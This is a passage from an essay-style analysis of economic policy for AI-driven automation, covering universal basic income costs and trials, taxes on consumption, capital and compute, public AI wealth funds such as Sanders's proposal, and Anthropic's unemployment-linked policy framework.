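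That shows the owners could afford to share, but gives them no reason to. Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. AI may let many more people make weapons such as engineered viruses. The law now forbids citizens to demand money by threatening to release one, but Trammell and Patel regard this as a political choice. With some imagination, they think, societies could give everyone enough power to insist on a say without letting anyone wreck the world. They compare this to people going to the gym after the physical work that kept them fit disappeared.

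Kulveit, commenting on their essay, replies that a virus would kill people but would not harm a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a strong reason to watch its population closely or to want it smaller. I find no answer to this in the essay. The proposal is also a poor substitute for a vote, because a threat that any one person can carry out gives power to the most reckless.

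Pensioners are more encouraging evidence. They no longer work, yet most rich countries spend more on their pensions than on schools, because they vote in large numbers and other people expect to grow old. But they vote in states whose soldiers, judges and tax officials are human, and most have children who work. No country has tested whether a vote is enough to secure this kind of support once all of those people are unnecessary. Because robots lag behind software, governments will probably replace office staff well before police officers and soldiers. Voters may therefore have some years in which their work is worth little but the state still can't act without people.

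## Universal basic income: design, cost and trial results

People who lose their wages to automation could still vote for a universal basic income (UBI). The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity that promotes the idea, defines it as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. This excludes one-off grants and benefits that stop when the recipient finds a job. The definition doesn't set an amount, but most supporters mean enough to cover basic needs.

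### Schemes that resemble it

Under a negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, the tax office pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment gradually as they earn more. A guaranteed minimum income only tops people up to a fixed floor, so the payment falls faster as they earn more. The table compares the three schemes when each pays $12,000 a year to someone with no other income.

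| Other income | UBI | Negative income tax that falls by 50 cents per dollar earned | Guaranteed minimum income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who takes a $10,000 job under the guaranteed minimum income still ends up with $12,000, so the job adds nothing to their income. Under the negative income tax they have $17,000. A UBI leaves them with $22,000 before tax, but if the government funds it with a 50 percent tax on all other income, they also end up with $17,000. A government can therefore give low earners the same income through either a UBI or a negative income tax. But under a negative income tax, the tax office needs to know what people earn before it can pay the right amount, whereas a UBI pays the same amount every month, including to people who have just lost their jobs.

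Elon Musk's "universal high income" would work like a UBI but pay much more. Pavithran, in *‘Best way’ to handle mass AI layoffs?*, describes it as regular federal cheques to offset unemployment caused by AI. According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Musk expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps as few as 10, and poverty to disappear. The plan depends on that forecast, because paying every American adult $5,000 a month would cost about half of today's GDP.

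### Who proposes it now

Automation is an old argument for a guaranteed income. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling wrote to President Johnson that machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and asked for an adequate income for everyone as a right. US unemployment then fell from about 5 percent to below 4 percent in two years.

Later campaigns mostly aimed to reduce poverty or the cost of welfare, according to City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. Swiss voters rejected a basic income by more than three to one in 2016. Many of the new supporters are investors and heads of technology companies.

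Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour, though he would first try to slow job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sorts the company's proposals by unemployment rate and lists basic income only at the most severe level, above 10 percent, as one of several options. Unemployment in the company's own extreme scenario is 11.9 percent, not far above that threshold, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would want a basic income even then.

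Sam Altman put $14 million into testing universal basic income but has since said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). He now prefers that people own a share of AI companies or of computing power, because he doubts that a fixed cash payment would be enough on its own.

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who used to be cautious about universal basic income, has said that it deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption from AI. In October he was still considering the idea, as *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports, and ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) reports that he also wants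 a tax on AI revenue. Neither has committed the government to a payment. The head of the German employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and to create a similar number, which would justify helping people change jobs much more than paying everyone for life.

### What it would cost

The United States has about 268 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP and about three fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* cites an estimate of $3 trillion for payments of $10,000 a year. That works out at 300 million recipients, so it must include some children.

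These are gross costs. Most recipients would also pay some of the tax that funds the payment, so the net amount redistributed is smaller. Suppose a country of five adults pays each of them $12,000 and raises the money with a 15 percent tax on all other income.

| Other income | Payment | Tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 |
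| $50,000 | $12,000 | $7,500 | +$4,500 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $250,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 | −$25,500 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but only $25,500 is redistributed. The other $34,500 goes back to the people who paid it. A steeper tax would reduce the net cost because fewer people would receive more than they pay. In 2017 the philosopher Karl Widerquist estimated the net cost of a basic income of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child at $539 billion, about a sixth of the gross cost. He assumed a 50 percent tax on other income, so a single adult earning more than $24,000 would gain nothing.

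Supporters are right that the net figure is a better measure of redistribution, but the gross figure determines how much tax the government has to take from each extra dollar people earn. Cutting other benefits would reduce the bill, but Social Security, the largest of them, would be hard to replace because it pays the average retired American worker about $2,000 a month, twice as much as this UBI.

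If AI makes the economy grow, the same payment becomes easier to afford. The next table uses Korinek and colleagues' GDP figures for the start of 2030 and a constant payment of $1,000 a month in today's money.

| Scenario | GDP compared with mid-2026 | Gross cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | +6% | 9.5% |
| Modest | +7% | 9.3% |
| Substantial | +15% | 8.7% |
| Extreme | +40% | 7.1% |

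Growth barely reduces the UBI's cost as a share of GDP except in the extreme scenario. In the modest and substantial scenarios, the UBI would cost more than everything AI adds to GDP, so it would also have to draw on income that people would have had without AI. In the extreme scenario, it would cost a little under a third of what AI adds. If output rose tenfold under full automation, the UBI would cost about 1 percent of GDP.

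A UBI would also compensate the people AI harms poorly. In the extreme scenario, making up knowledge workers' losses would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. That is more than the UBI would cost, and it would go to far fewer people. Each knowledge worker would need around $40,000 a year, more than three times what the UBI would pay them. Electricians, whose wages rise by a third in that scenario, would receive the UBI too. Where AI replaces people but is only a little cheaper than they are, full compensation would use up 84 percent of the GDP gain. Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has ever made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

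### What the trials found

Of the best-known programmes, only those in Kenya and Alaska pay everyone in a given area. The others chose individuals, usually poor ones, and compared them with similar people who received little or nothing.

| Programme | Who receives what | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40, $1,000 a month for three years | 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
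| GiveDirectly, Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages, about $23 a month for 12 years | No overall change after two years, but more self-employment |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in the second year |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people living alone, €1,200 a month for three years | No detectable change |
| Stockton, California, 2019–21 | 125 people in poorer neighbourhoods, $500 a month for two years | More full-time work in the first year |
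| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | No change in employment, more part-time work |

The OpenResearch trial is the most informative about rich countries because it was large and paid a substantial sum. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, and that recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For every dollar the trial paid out, household income from other sources fell by at least 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

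The reduction in work comes to about 70 hours a year, or less than two weeks of full-time work. The American government found similar reductions when it tested negative income taxes between 1968 and 1982, with husbands cutting their work by about two weeks a year and wives by about three. A sceptic quoted by Semafor in April 2026 stressed that recipients in American trials had worked less and shown little sign of becoming entrepreneurs. Both points are fair, but people who received $12,000 a year still did most of their former work.

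The trials with more encouraging results are weaker evidence. In Stockton, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 percent in the first year, while the comparison group's share rose from 32 to 37 percent. The recipients' gain amounts to 15 of 125 people, and the pandemic disrupted the second year. The German group was about as small. If weekly hours typically vary by 10 from person to person, a trial with a group that small can't reliably detect a fall of less than about two hours, so the German result doesn't contradict the American one.

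Finland ran a narrower trial, replacing an unemployment benefit with a €560 payment of the same size. Recipients could keep it if they found work and did not have to look for any. This cut the effective tax on taking a full-time job by 23 percentage points, yet employment did not change in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than others, but the government had by then tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the cause is uncertain. The result suggests that weak financial incentives were not the main thing keeping this group out of work.

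Alaska's dividend comes from a state fund that invests oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on total employment, but the share of people in part-time jobs rose by 1.8 percentage points. They argue that some Alaskans work less, but residents spend more in local shops and restaurants, which then hire.

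In the OpenResearch trial, more than half of the extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). In Stockton, food was the largest category, and less than 1 percent went on alcohol and tobacco. German recipients, who knew the payments would end after three years, saved a large part of them. Kenyan recipients started businesses. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that villages with the 12-year payments had more enterprises and higher profits than villages whose payments stopped after two years, though both had received the same amount by then. People apparently invest more when they know the money will continue.

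The effects on health were smaller than many supporters had hoped. Recipients in OpenResearch's trial felt less stress and had more secure access to food in the first year, but these gains faded by the second, and their physical health did not improve. German and Finnish recipients reported greater life satisfaction, though fewer than a third of the Finns answered the survey.

The best evidence on prices is from a different GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent, although the transfers equalled more than 15 percent of the local economy's annual output. Households that received nothing also gained, because shops and workshops had spare capacity and sold more. These results may not apply to a city such as San Francisco, where builders add few homes. If every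 tenant there had another $1,000 a month, landlords could raise rents and take some of the money.

### What the trials can't show

No trial has tested a UBI as a replacement for wages. The OpenResearch payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent, and the recipients could keep their jobs. These trials don't show whether people would be content living only on a UBI, or how they would spend their time.

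Outside money paid for almost all the trials, with donors funding OpenResearch, GiveDirectly, Stockton and the German pilot. Recipients therefore got the payment without the tax that a national scheme would need. In the five-person example, the person earning $80,000 gains nothing from a UBI but keeps 15 cents less of each extra dollar, which gives them some reason to work less, an effect the trials don't measure.

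Short trials also give people little reason to rearrange their lives. A 30-year-old who will receive €1,200 a month for three years would be foolish to abandon a career, but might do so if the payments were certain to last for life. And a few hundred recipients across a country are too few to change its wages or attitudes to work.

Iran came closest to a national test. In late 2010 its government cut subsidies on fuel and bread and started paying cash to almost every household, at first about 29 percent of median household income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no evidence that people worked less overall. But the government didn't raise the payment as prices rose, so it soon lost most of its value.

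### Objections to a basic income

The case against UBI depends heavily on how much work is left for people. People still do most of the work in a partly automated economy, such as the extreme scenario for 2030, but no human work is needed in a fully automated one.

The main objection to UBI today is that it would discourage work. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that AI won't create a jobless dystopia but that paying people a lot not to work would. If all Americans reacted like OpenResearch's recipients, a UBI of $1,000 a month would reduce earnings by about $670 billion a year, or 2 percent of GDP. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the payment, because $12,000 a year matters less to people with good salaries, but it leaves out the effect of the taxes that would fund it. The lost work would do the most harm in jobs that machines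 can't do, such as nursing. If employers had to pay more to fill those jobs, they would have more reason to automate them.

If a UBI leads some people to work less, the harm is smaller where jobs are scarce. When two people want the same job and one stops looking, the work still gets done. Under full automation this objection disappears, and a UBI might only make it more expensive to hire a human priest or therapist.

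Funding a UBI similarly becomes harder politically as it becomes easier economically. In Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, the economist Jesse Rothstein says the only way to pay for a UBI is to tax the machines' very rich owners heavily. Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that she worries those who benefit from AI will later ask why they should have to pay. This suggests that governments should legislate before the fortunes exist, while people are still unsure who will benefit.

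Many people fear a loss of purpose more than a loss of income. Amodei thinks finding meaning is ultimately the more important problem, and policy can only give society time to work on it. Unemployed people are much unhappier than their lower income alone would explain, partly, it seems, because others expect them to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, though little changed except that they now counted as pensioners.

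In a partly automated economy, a UBI could leave some people feeling useless while their neighbours go to work. If nobody had a job, there would be less shame in not having one. Automation would have caused the job losses, and withholding the UBI would not bring the jobs back. Shame is only part of the problem, though, because work also gives people company, a daily routine and the feeling that others need them.

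In a UBI funded by taxes, the rich pay back more than they receive, so including them is less wasteful than it looks. Means tests also miss people who qualify. About one in five Americans eligible for the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, don't claim it. Still, targeting is much cheaper while most people have jobs. If a tenth of American adults had no income and the rest earned enough to live on, a guaranteed minimum of $1,000 a month would cost about $320 billion a year, a tenth as much as a UBI. If nine tenths had no income, it would cost $2.9 trillion, and the means test would save very little. A targeted scheme could therefore start small and grow into something close to a UBI as automation advances, if its administrators could cope with tens of millions of new claims at once.

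Automation strengthens the objection that a UBI makes people dependent on the state. Today a UBI might make people more independent, because officials couldn't stop the payment over a missed appointment and workers could more easily leave a bad employer. After full automation, people without capital would depend on it completely and could not go back to work if a government cut it. Weeks warns that payments from private companies would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, which would be worse because customers can't vote out a company's managers.

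Governments have cut or cancelled cash payments they had promised. Ontario started a three-year basic income trial with about 4,000 participants in 2017, and a newly elected government cancelled it the following year. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed half of the money for the state's annual dividend to residents, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled that he had the power to do so. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full payment, but the legislature has not gone back to the old formula for setting it.

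## Taxes, public ownership and support for jobs

Governments would have to fund a basic income, or any other support, from a tax system that relies heavily on wages. Taxes linked to employment bring in about three quarters of federal revenue in the United States and over 42 percent of tax receipts in the United Kingdom, according to an online critique of AI tax proposals by djarid. If labour's share of income falls, this revenue shrinks relative to the economy while more people need help.

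Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate how much a tax on wages can raise. A higher rate takes more of each dollar earned but also leads people to work less, so at some rate revenue peaks. At that rate:

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With an ε of 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, and less than 10 percent when it is 10 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP. A tax on wages could not raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29 percent, and at 29 percent the tax rate would have to be about 87 percent.

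Revenue from wage taxes need not fall, because output could grow as fast as labour's share of it shrinks. But that revenue would be smaller relative to the economy, and far more people might depend on it.

### What governments could tax instead

| Tax on | Who pays | What it discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, and the poor most relative to income | Buying things instead of doing them at home | Cash sales, untaxed goods |
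| Income from capital | Savers and shareholders | Saving and investment | Investing or reporting profits abroad |
| Wealth | Mainly the rich | Saving and investment | Undervaluing private firms, moving abroad |
| Inheritance | Heirs to large fortunes | Saving for heirs | Trusts, gifts before death |
| Land | Landowners | Almost nothing | Disputing the valuation |
| Robots | Firms that automate, and their customers | Productive investment, but also layoffs | Calling the machine something else, moving the factory |
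| Compute | AI companies and their customers | Building data centres | Building them abroad |

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces, because a constant consumption tax doesn't penalise saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10 percent a year. With a 25 percent sales tax, the money buys $80 of goods now or $88 of goods next year, so the return on saving is still 10 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income cuts that return to 5 percent. Over 30 years, the saver's money grows about 17-fold under the sales tax and about fourfold under the capital income tax.

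People who are already rich can't escape the sales tax by waiting to spend their money, so it works like a one-time tax of 20 percent on existing wealth. The poor spend a larger share of their income, but they come out ahead if the government returns the money as equal payments to everyone.

Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, because people consume roughly two thirds of what they earn. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to a fifth of output, the rate would have to be 125 percent.

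Trammell and Patel have a different objection. In an addition to their essay, Trammell argues that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would still let ownership concentrate until a few people held all the capital. The tax would share out the goods but not the power that comes with owning the machines. They therefore prefer a steep tax on capital itself, especially on large inheritances. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money left unspent because they died earlier than planned, so taxing it discourages less saving.

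A wealth tax takes a smaller share of investment income if fast growth raises returns. A tax of 1 percent a year takes a fifth of the income from an asset that returns 5 percent, but only a twentieth of the income from one that returns 20 percent. Land taxes discourage almost no productive activity, but they can't raise more than the land earns. Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of income. The share is much higher if urban land is included, but Trammell and Patel still don't expect taxes on land and other natural resources alone to contain inequality.

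### Robots, compute and unusually high profits

Supporters of a robot tax argue that it protects workers while they adjust. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best rate for the United States was between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that governments should tax robots only until today's routine workers retire. Both results suggest a small tax, which would hardly affect the decision to automate when a machine costs a tenth of the wage.

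Korinek and Lockwood distinguish machines that firms use in production from services that people consume. A tax on a factory's robots raises the cost of everything the factory makes and shrinks output. Taxes on a robot that cleans someone's house, or on AI subscriptions that people buy for themselves, are ordinary consumption taxes, which governments could collect through existing sales taxes or value-added taxes (VAT). Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have also argued that taxing machines that replace labour could steer inventors towards machines that help workers, but this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

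djarid accepts that the tax base is eroding but objects that this approach protects AI capital from taxation in the near term. That is only partly fair, because Korinek and Lockwood want heavy taxes on rents. Suppose a company invests $100, would have gone ahead for a profit of $10, and makes $40. The government could take 90 percent of the extra $30 without putting the company off.

Rents are hard to recognise. If four companies each invest $100, three lose everything and the fourth gets back $440, the winner seems to have made a huge profit, but the four together earned only 10 percent. A heavy tax on the winner's profit would make all four investments unattractive.

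Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest what they earn, so human consumption is too small a tax base. Taxing the AIs' capital raises money now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. If people care more about steady consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent when capital would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year. Starting from capital of 100, the 4 percent tax raises 4.8 in the first year and the 11 percent tax raises 13.2. But capital grows by 15 percent a year under the lower tax and 7 percent under the higher one, so after about 14 years the lower tax raises more each year. These results assume that the government can still collect taxes from the AIs.

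### Why capital taxes cost more, and capital leaves faster

Taxing capital discourages saving today, but the resulting loss of output is limited. In a standard growth model where capital receives a third of income, cutting the saving rate by a quarter eventually makes the economy about 13 percent smaller than it would have been. Growth then returns to its old rate, because technology drives long-run growth.

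In a fully automated economy, saving drives growth. Suppose capital returns 20 percent and owners reinvest three quarters of their income, so the economy grows by 15 percent a year. If the government taxes capital income at 25 percent and the recipients of the revenue spend it, growth falls to about 11 percent. After 20 years, the economy is about half the size it would have been without the tax. Trammell and Patel think a capital tax would be worth the lost growth to anyone who wants to limit inequality.

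Capital could also leave more easily. An investor can move capital abroad by building the next factory there, without shipping an existing one. Suppose an investor has 100 of capital in each of two countries, and none of it wears out. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor reinvests all profits in the other.

| Years after the tax rise | Ratio of capital in the low-tax country to the high-tax one, 5% return | Same ratio, 100% return |
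|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 511 |

Depreciation makes the shift even faster. AI chips lose value so quickly that a country that attracted no new ones would have only a third of its original stock, by value, after three years.

Many investments stay where they are today because skilled workers are scarce. Robot factories could move to places with hardly any people, and perhaps to international waters or space. Tax havens are also easy to punish today because their real economies are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might end up with a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it.

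International agreement on taxes would be more necessary under full automation than it is now, and probably harder to reach. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions.

### Giving people a share of the machines

Universal basic capital means giving every person an ownership stake in productive assets. On Patel's podcast, Imas preferred this to a basic income because shareholders have property rights, whereas elected officials can stop basic income payments. Choosing the assets is difficult, though. If a government gave everyone shares in Anthropic, the profits might instead go to a robotics company nobody had heard of. Broad index funds reduce this risk, since public companies still account for most American corporate value.

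Trammell would probably have the government raise a broad tax, buy shares at the market price and hand them out, so that no single well-known company bears the cost. This would be expensive, since a tenth of a $2 trillion company costs $200 billion.

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. A company with 100 shares could pay by issuing another 100 to a public fund, which would halve everyone else's stake without using any cash. Seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the fund, which would pay Americans 5 percent of its value each year, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion, according to Cappelletti's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership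 of AI* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days, according to Thomson Reuters.

Economically, this is a tax on existing capital, which can't discourage investments that companies have already made. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless consider such taxes impractical, because investors who have seen one seizure will expect another. The bill gives them some reason for this, because companies would also have to hand over half of any shares they issued later. That would make it more expensive to raise money for new data centres.

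A more immediate problem, according to Fortune (2026), is that OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit. Until companies pay dividends, the fund could pay Americans only by selling shares, about $350 billion worth a year. Fortune thought the bill unlikely to pass. The Next Web (2026) reports that Donald Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the bill confiscation, and that Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of 5 percent of profits as an attempt to buy off the public.

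A fund could also build its stake slowly. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all Americans. A fund that kept the shares would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 senior American officials were exploring government stakes in AI companies, with the proceeds going to households.

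Anthropic announced in October that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, values those shares at $75 billion to $100 billion. Americans earn that much in wages and benefits in about two days, at about $43 billion a day.

The table compares these funds with two that already exist. The payouts assume that Norway spends 3 percent of its fund a year, as its budget rule allows, and that the others pay out 5 percent.

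| Fund | Size | Per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About $2 trillion | $360,000 | $11,000, all through the government budget |
| Alaska | $92 billion | $124,000 | $6,000, of which residents usually get $1,000 to $2,000 in cash |
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Anthropic's planned fund | $75–100 billion | $220–290 | $11–15 |

A U.S. fund as large per person as Norway's would need more than $120 trillion, about four times annual GDP. An AI fund would also lack the advantage Norway and Alaska had of saving revenue over decades from oil on their own territory, without having to take companies from private owners.

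Still, a fund can grow until its payments are large enough. If automation raised annual returns to 20 percent and Sanders's fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, reinvesting the rest would make the fund 16 times as large after 20 years, and the annual payment would be almost $17,000. If AI fell short of expectations, the payment would stay small, but people would still have their wages. This is why Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings as insurance.

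Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get some of the computing capacity that runs advanced AI, to use, sell or give away. Most people would probably sell it, so it would work like a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. In Restrepo's model without further technical progress, a unit of compute earns a constant income however large the economy becomes. Income from a fixed amount of compute would therefore shrink relative to output, while income from a fixed share of all compute would grow with output.

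### The AI dividend in Texas

James Talarico, a Democrat, made an "AI dividend" the centre of his 2026 campaign for the US Senate in Texas. Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* that Talarico told a crowd of about 1,300 in Arlington that AI companies use the public's intellectual property and that "we want our royalty checks". He also said every citizen would own a piece of the companies, which is a shareholding rather than a royalty. The fee that Raghavan and Schneier (2023) proposed in *The AI Dividend* is closer to a royalty. It would apply to generative AI that uses data from people who never signed over their rights, and companies would owe it whether or not they made a profit, whereas a shareholder gets nothing from a company that fails.

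Cobler (2026) reports in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico won on 3 November and became the first Democrat Texans elected to the Senate since 1988. His win shows that a candidate can campaign on a dividend in a conservative state and win, but it doesn't show how many voters wanted the dividend, because his platform also included a higher minimum wage, universal child care and medical debt relief.

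### Keeping people in work

Shares take years to pay much, and people who lose their jobs need help sooner. One option is a retention credit, a tax cut for firms that keep workers and move them into new roles. If a worker costs $100 a day and AI costs $80, a credit of just over $20 saves the job. If AI costs $10, the credit has to exceed $90, and the government pays almost the whole wage. The United States offered a retention credit during the pandemic, and the program attracted widespread fraud. Such subsidies can save jobs in a recession, but they also keep workers in unproductive firms.

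Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job. An American scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 got $5,000 a year. The scheme raised employment enough to pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax. Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American scheme stopped taking new applicants in 2022.

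Retraining has a mixed record. A large American evaluation found that career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings modestly, while general government training courses have often done little. Programmes that train people for particular employers and industries do much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that the best raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent. But these programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not hold for everyone who loses a job. They also need an industry that keeps hiring after the course ends.

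Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people. If there were 10 percent less work, cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 would keep everyone employed. Weekly pay would fall by 10 percent unless hourly pay rose by 11 percent, and that raise would give employers more reason to automate. When German unions began cutting the standard week in the mid-1980s, hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay steady, and Jennifer Hunt found no gain in employment.

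A job guarantee goes further, because the state hires anyone who can't find work. From 2020, a trial in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered paid work to all long-term unemployed residents. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and felt better about their lives. The trial covered only one small town, but it addresses the loss of purpose, which a cash payment doesn't. If machines could do all the work better, the jobs would exist only to benefit the people doing them. Korinek and Lockwood cite research concluding that governments should then require work in return for support only if working benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves, such as giving their days structure.

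### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States in June that ties many of these measures to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts for all working-age adults, which could hold shares in AI companies; wage insurance; retention credits; training grants; easier entry to licensed occupations |
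| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits; basic support for people whose benefits have run out and for new workers who can't find a job; rules that slow the pace of layoffs |
| Above historical peaks | Benefits that converge on a common floor; new taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use; possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund; more public spending on care and community work |

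Anthropic wants any rules that slow layoffs to bind all firms equally, because a firm that held back alone would lose its market to competitors. It also warns that some of the early measures could do harm later by tying income more closely to employment. It expects to drop them if mass unemployment becomes permanent.

Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* mocked Anthropic's framework as "a concept of a plan" because the company doesn't know how many jobs will be lost and isn't ready to recommend specific policies for the worst case. Alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship programme, about 0.02 percent of investors' valuation of the company.

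Using the unemployment rate as the trigger is a more serious weakness. In Anthropic's own extreme scenario, if knowledge workers' pay could fall freely, most would take a large pay cut instead of losing their jobs, so the unemployment rate would reflect little of the harm. The rate also misses young people who never find a first job and stop looking. Anthropic recognises part of this and wants governments to watch wages, participation and labour's share of income as well, but it sets no thresholds for them.

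### What has become law, and who is left out

Wage insurance, retraining and retention credits suit partial automation, when other jobs exist and the worker costs nearly as much as the machine. Under full automation, the remaining options are taxes on consumption and capital, public or individual ownership of capital, and cash payments. Ownership schemes have to start during the partial stage because they need time to grow, and taking half of a company becomes harder as its owners become more powerful.

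American law has moved in this direction only slightly. A 2025 act created "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for those born between 2025 and 2028. More than 60 million children had accounts by October 2026, according to Diamandis. By age 18, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 at a 5 percent annual return and about $26,600 at 20 percent. The same act permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines.

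Almost all these proposals would share the gains within one country. Suppose a British bank closes a call centre in Manila that paid $6 million a year in wages, and pays an American AI company $2 million instead. The American government can tax the AI company, and the British government can tax the bank's extra profit. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and has no new profit to tax. It could put VAT on the AI services its people buy, but they now have less money to spend. Anthropic notes that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection.

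In the podcast debate, Trammell urged poor countries to buy shares in the global economy now, through public funds or subsidies to their citizens. If a country with an income of $1,000 a person invested 5 percent of one year's income at a 20 percent annual return, the investment would be worth about $1,900 a person after 20 years. Imas thought an ordinary index fund might be enough if AI turned out like electricity, whose benefits went mostly to its users, but not if a few companies kept the profits, as they did with social media.

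Foreign shareholders would also face political risk in the countries where the companies are based. If Nigeria bought shares in American AI companies and Sanders's bill then passed, the new shares would halve the stakes of all existing shareholders, including Nigeria, and the dividend would go only to Americans.
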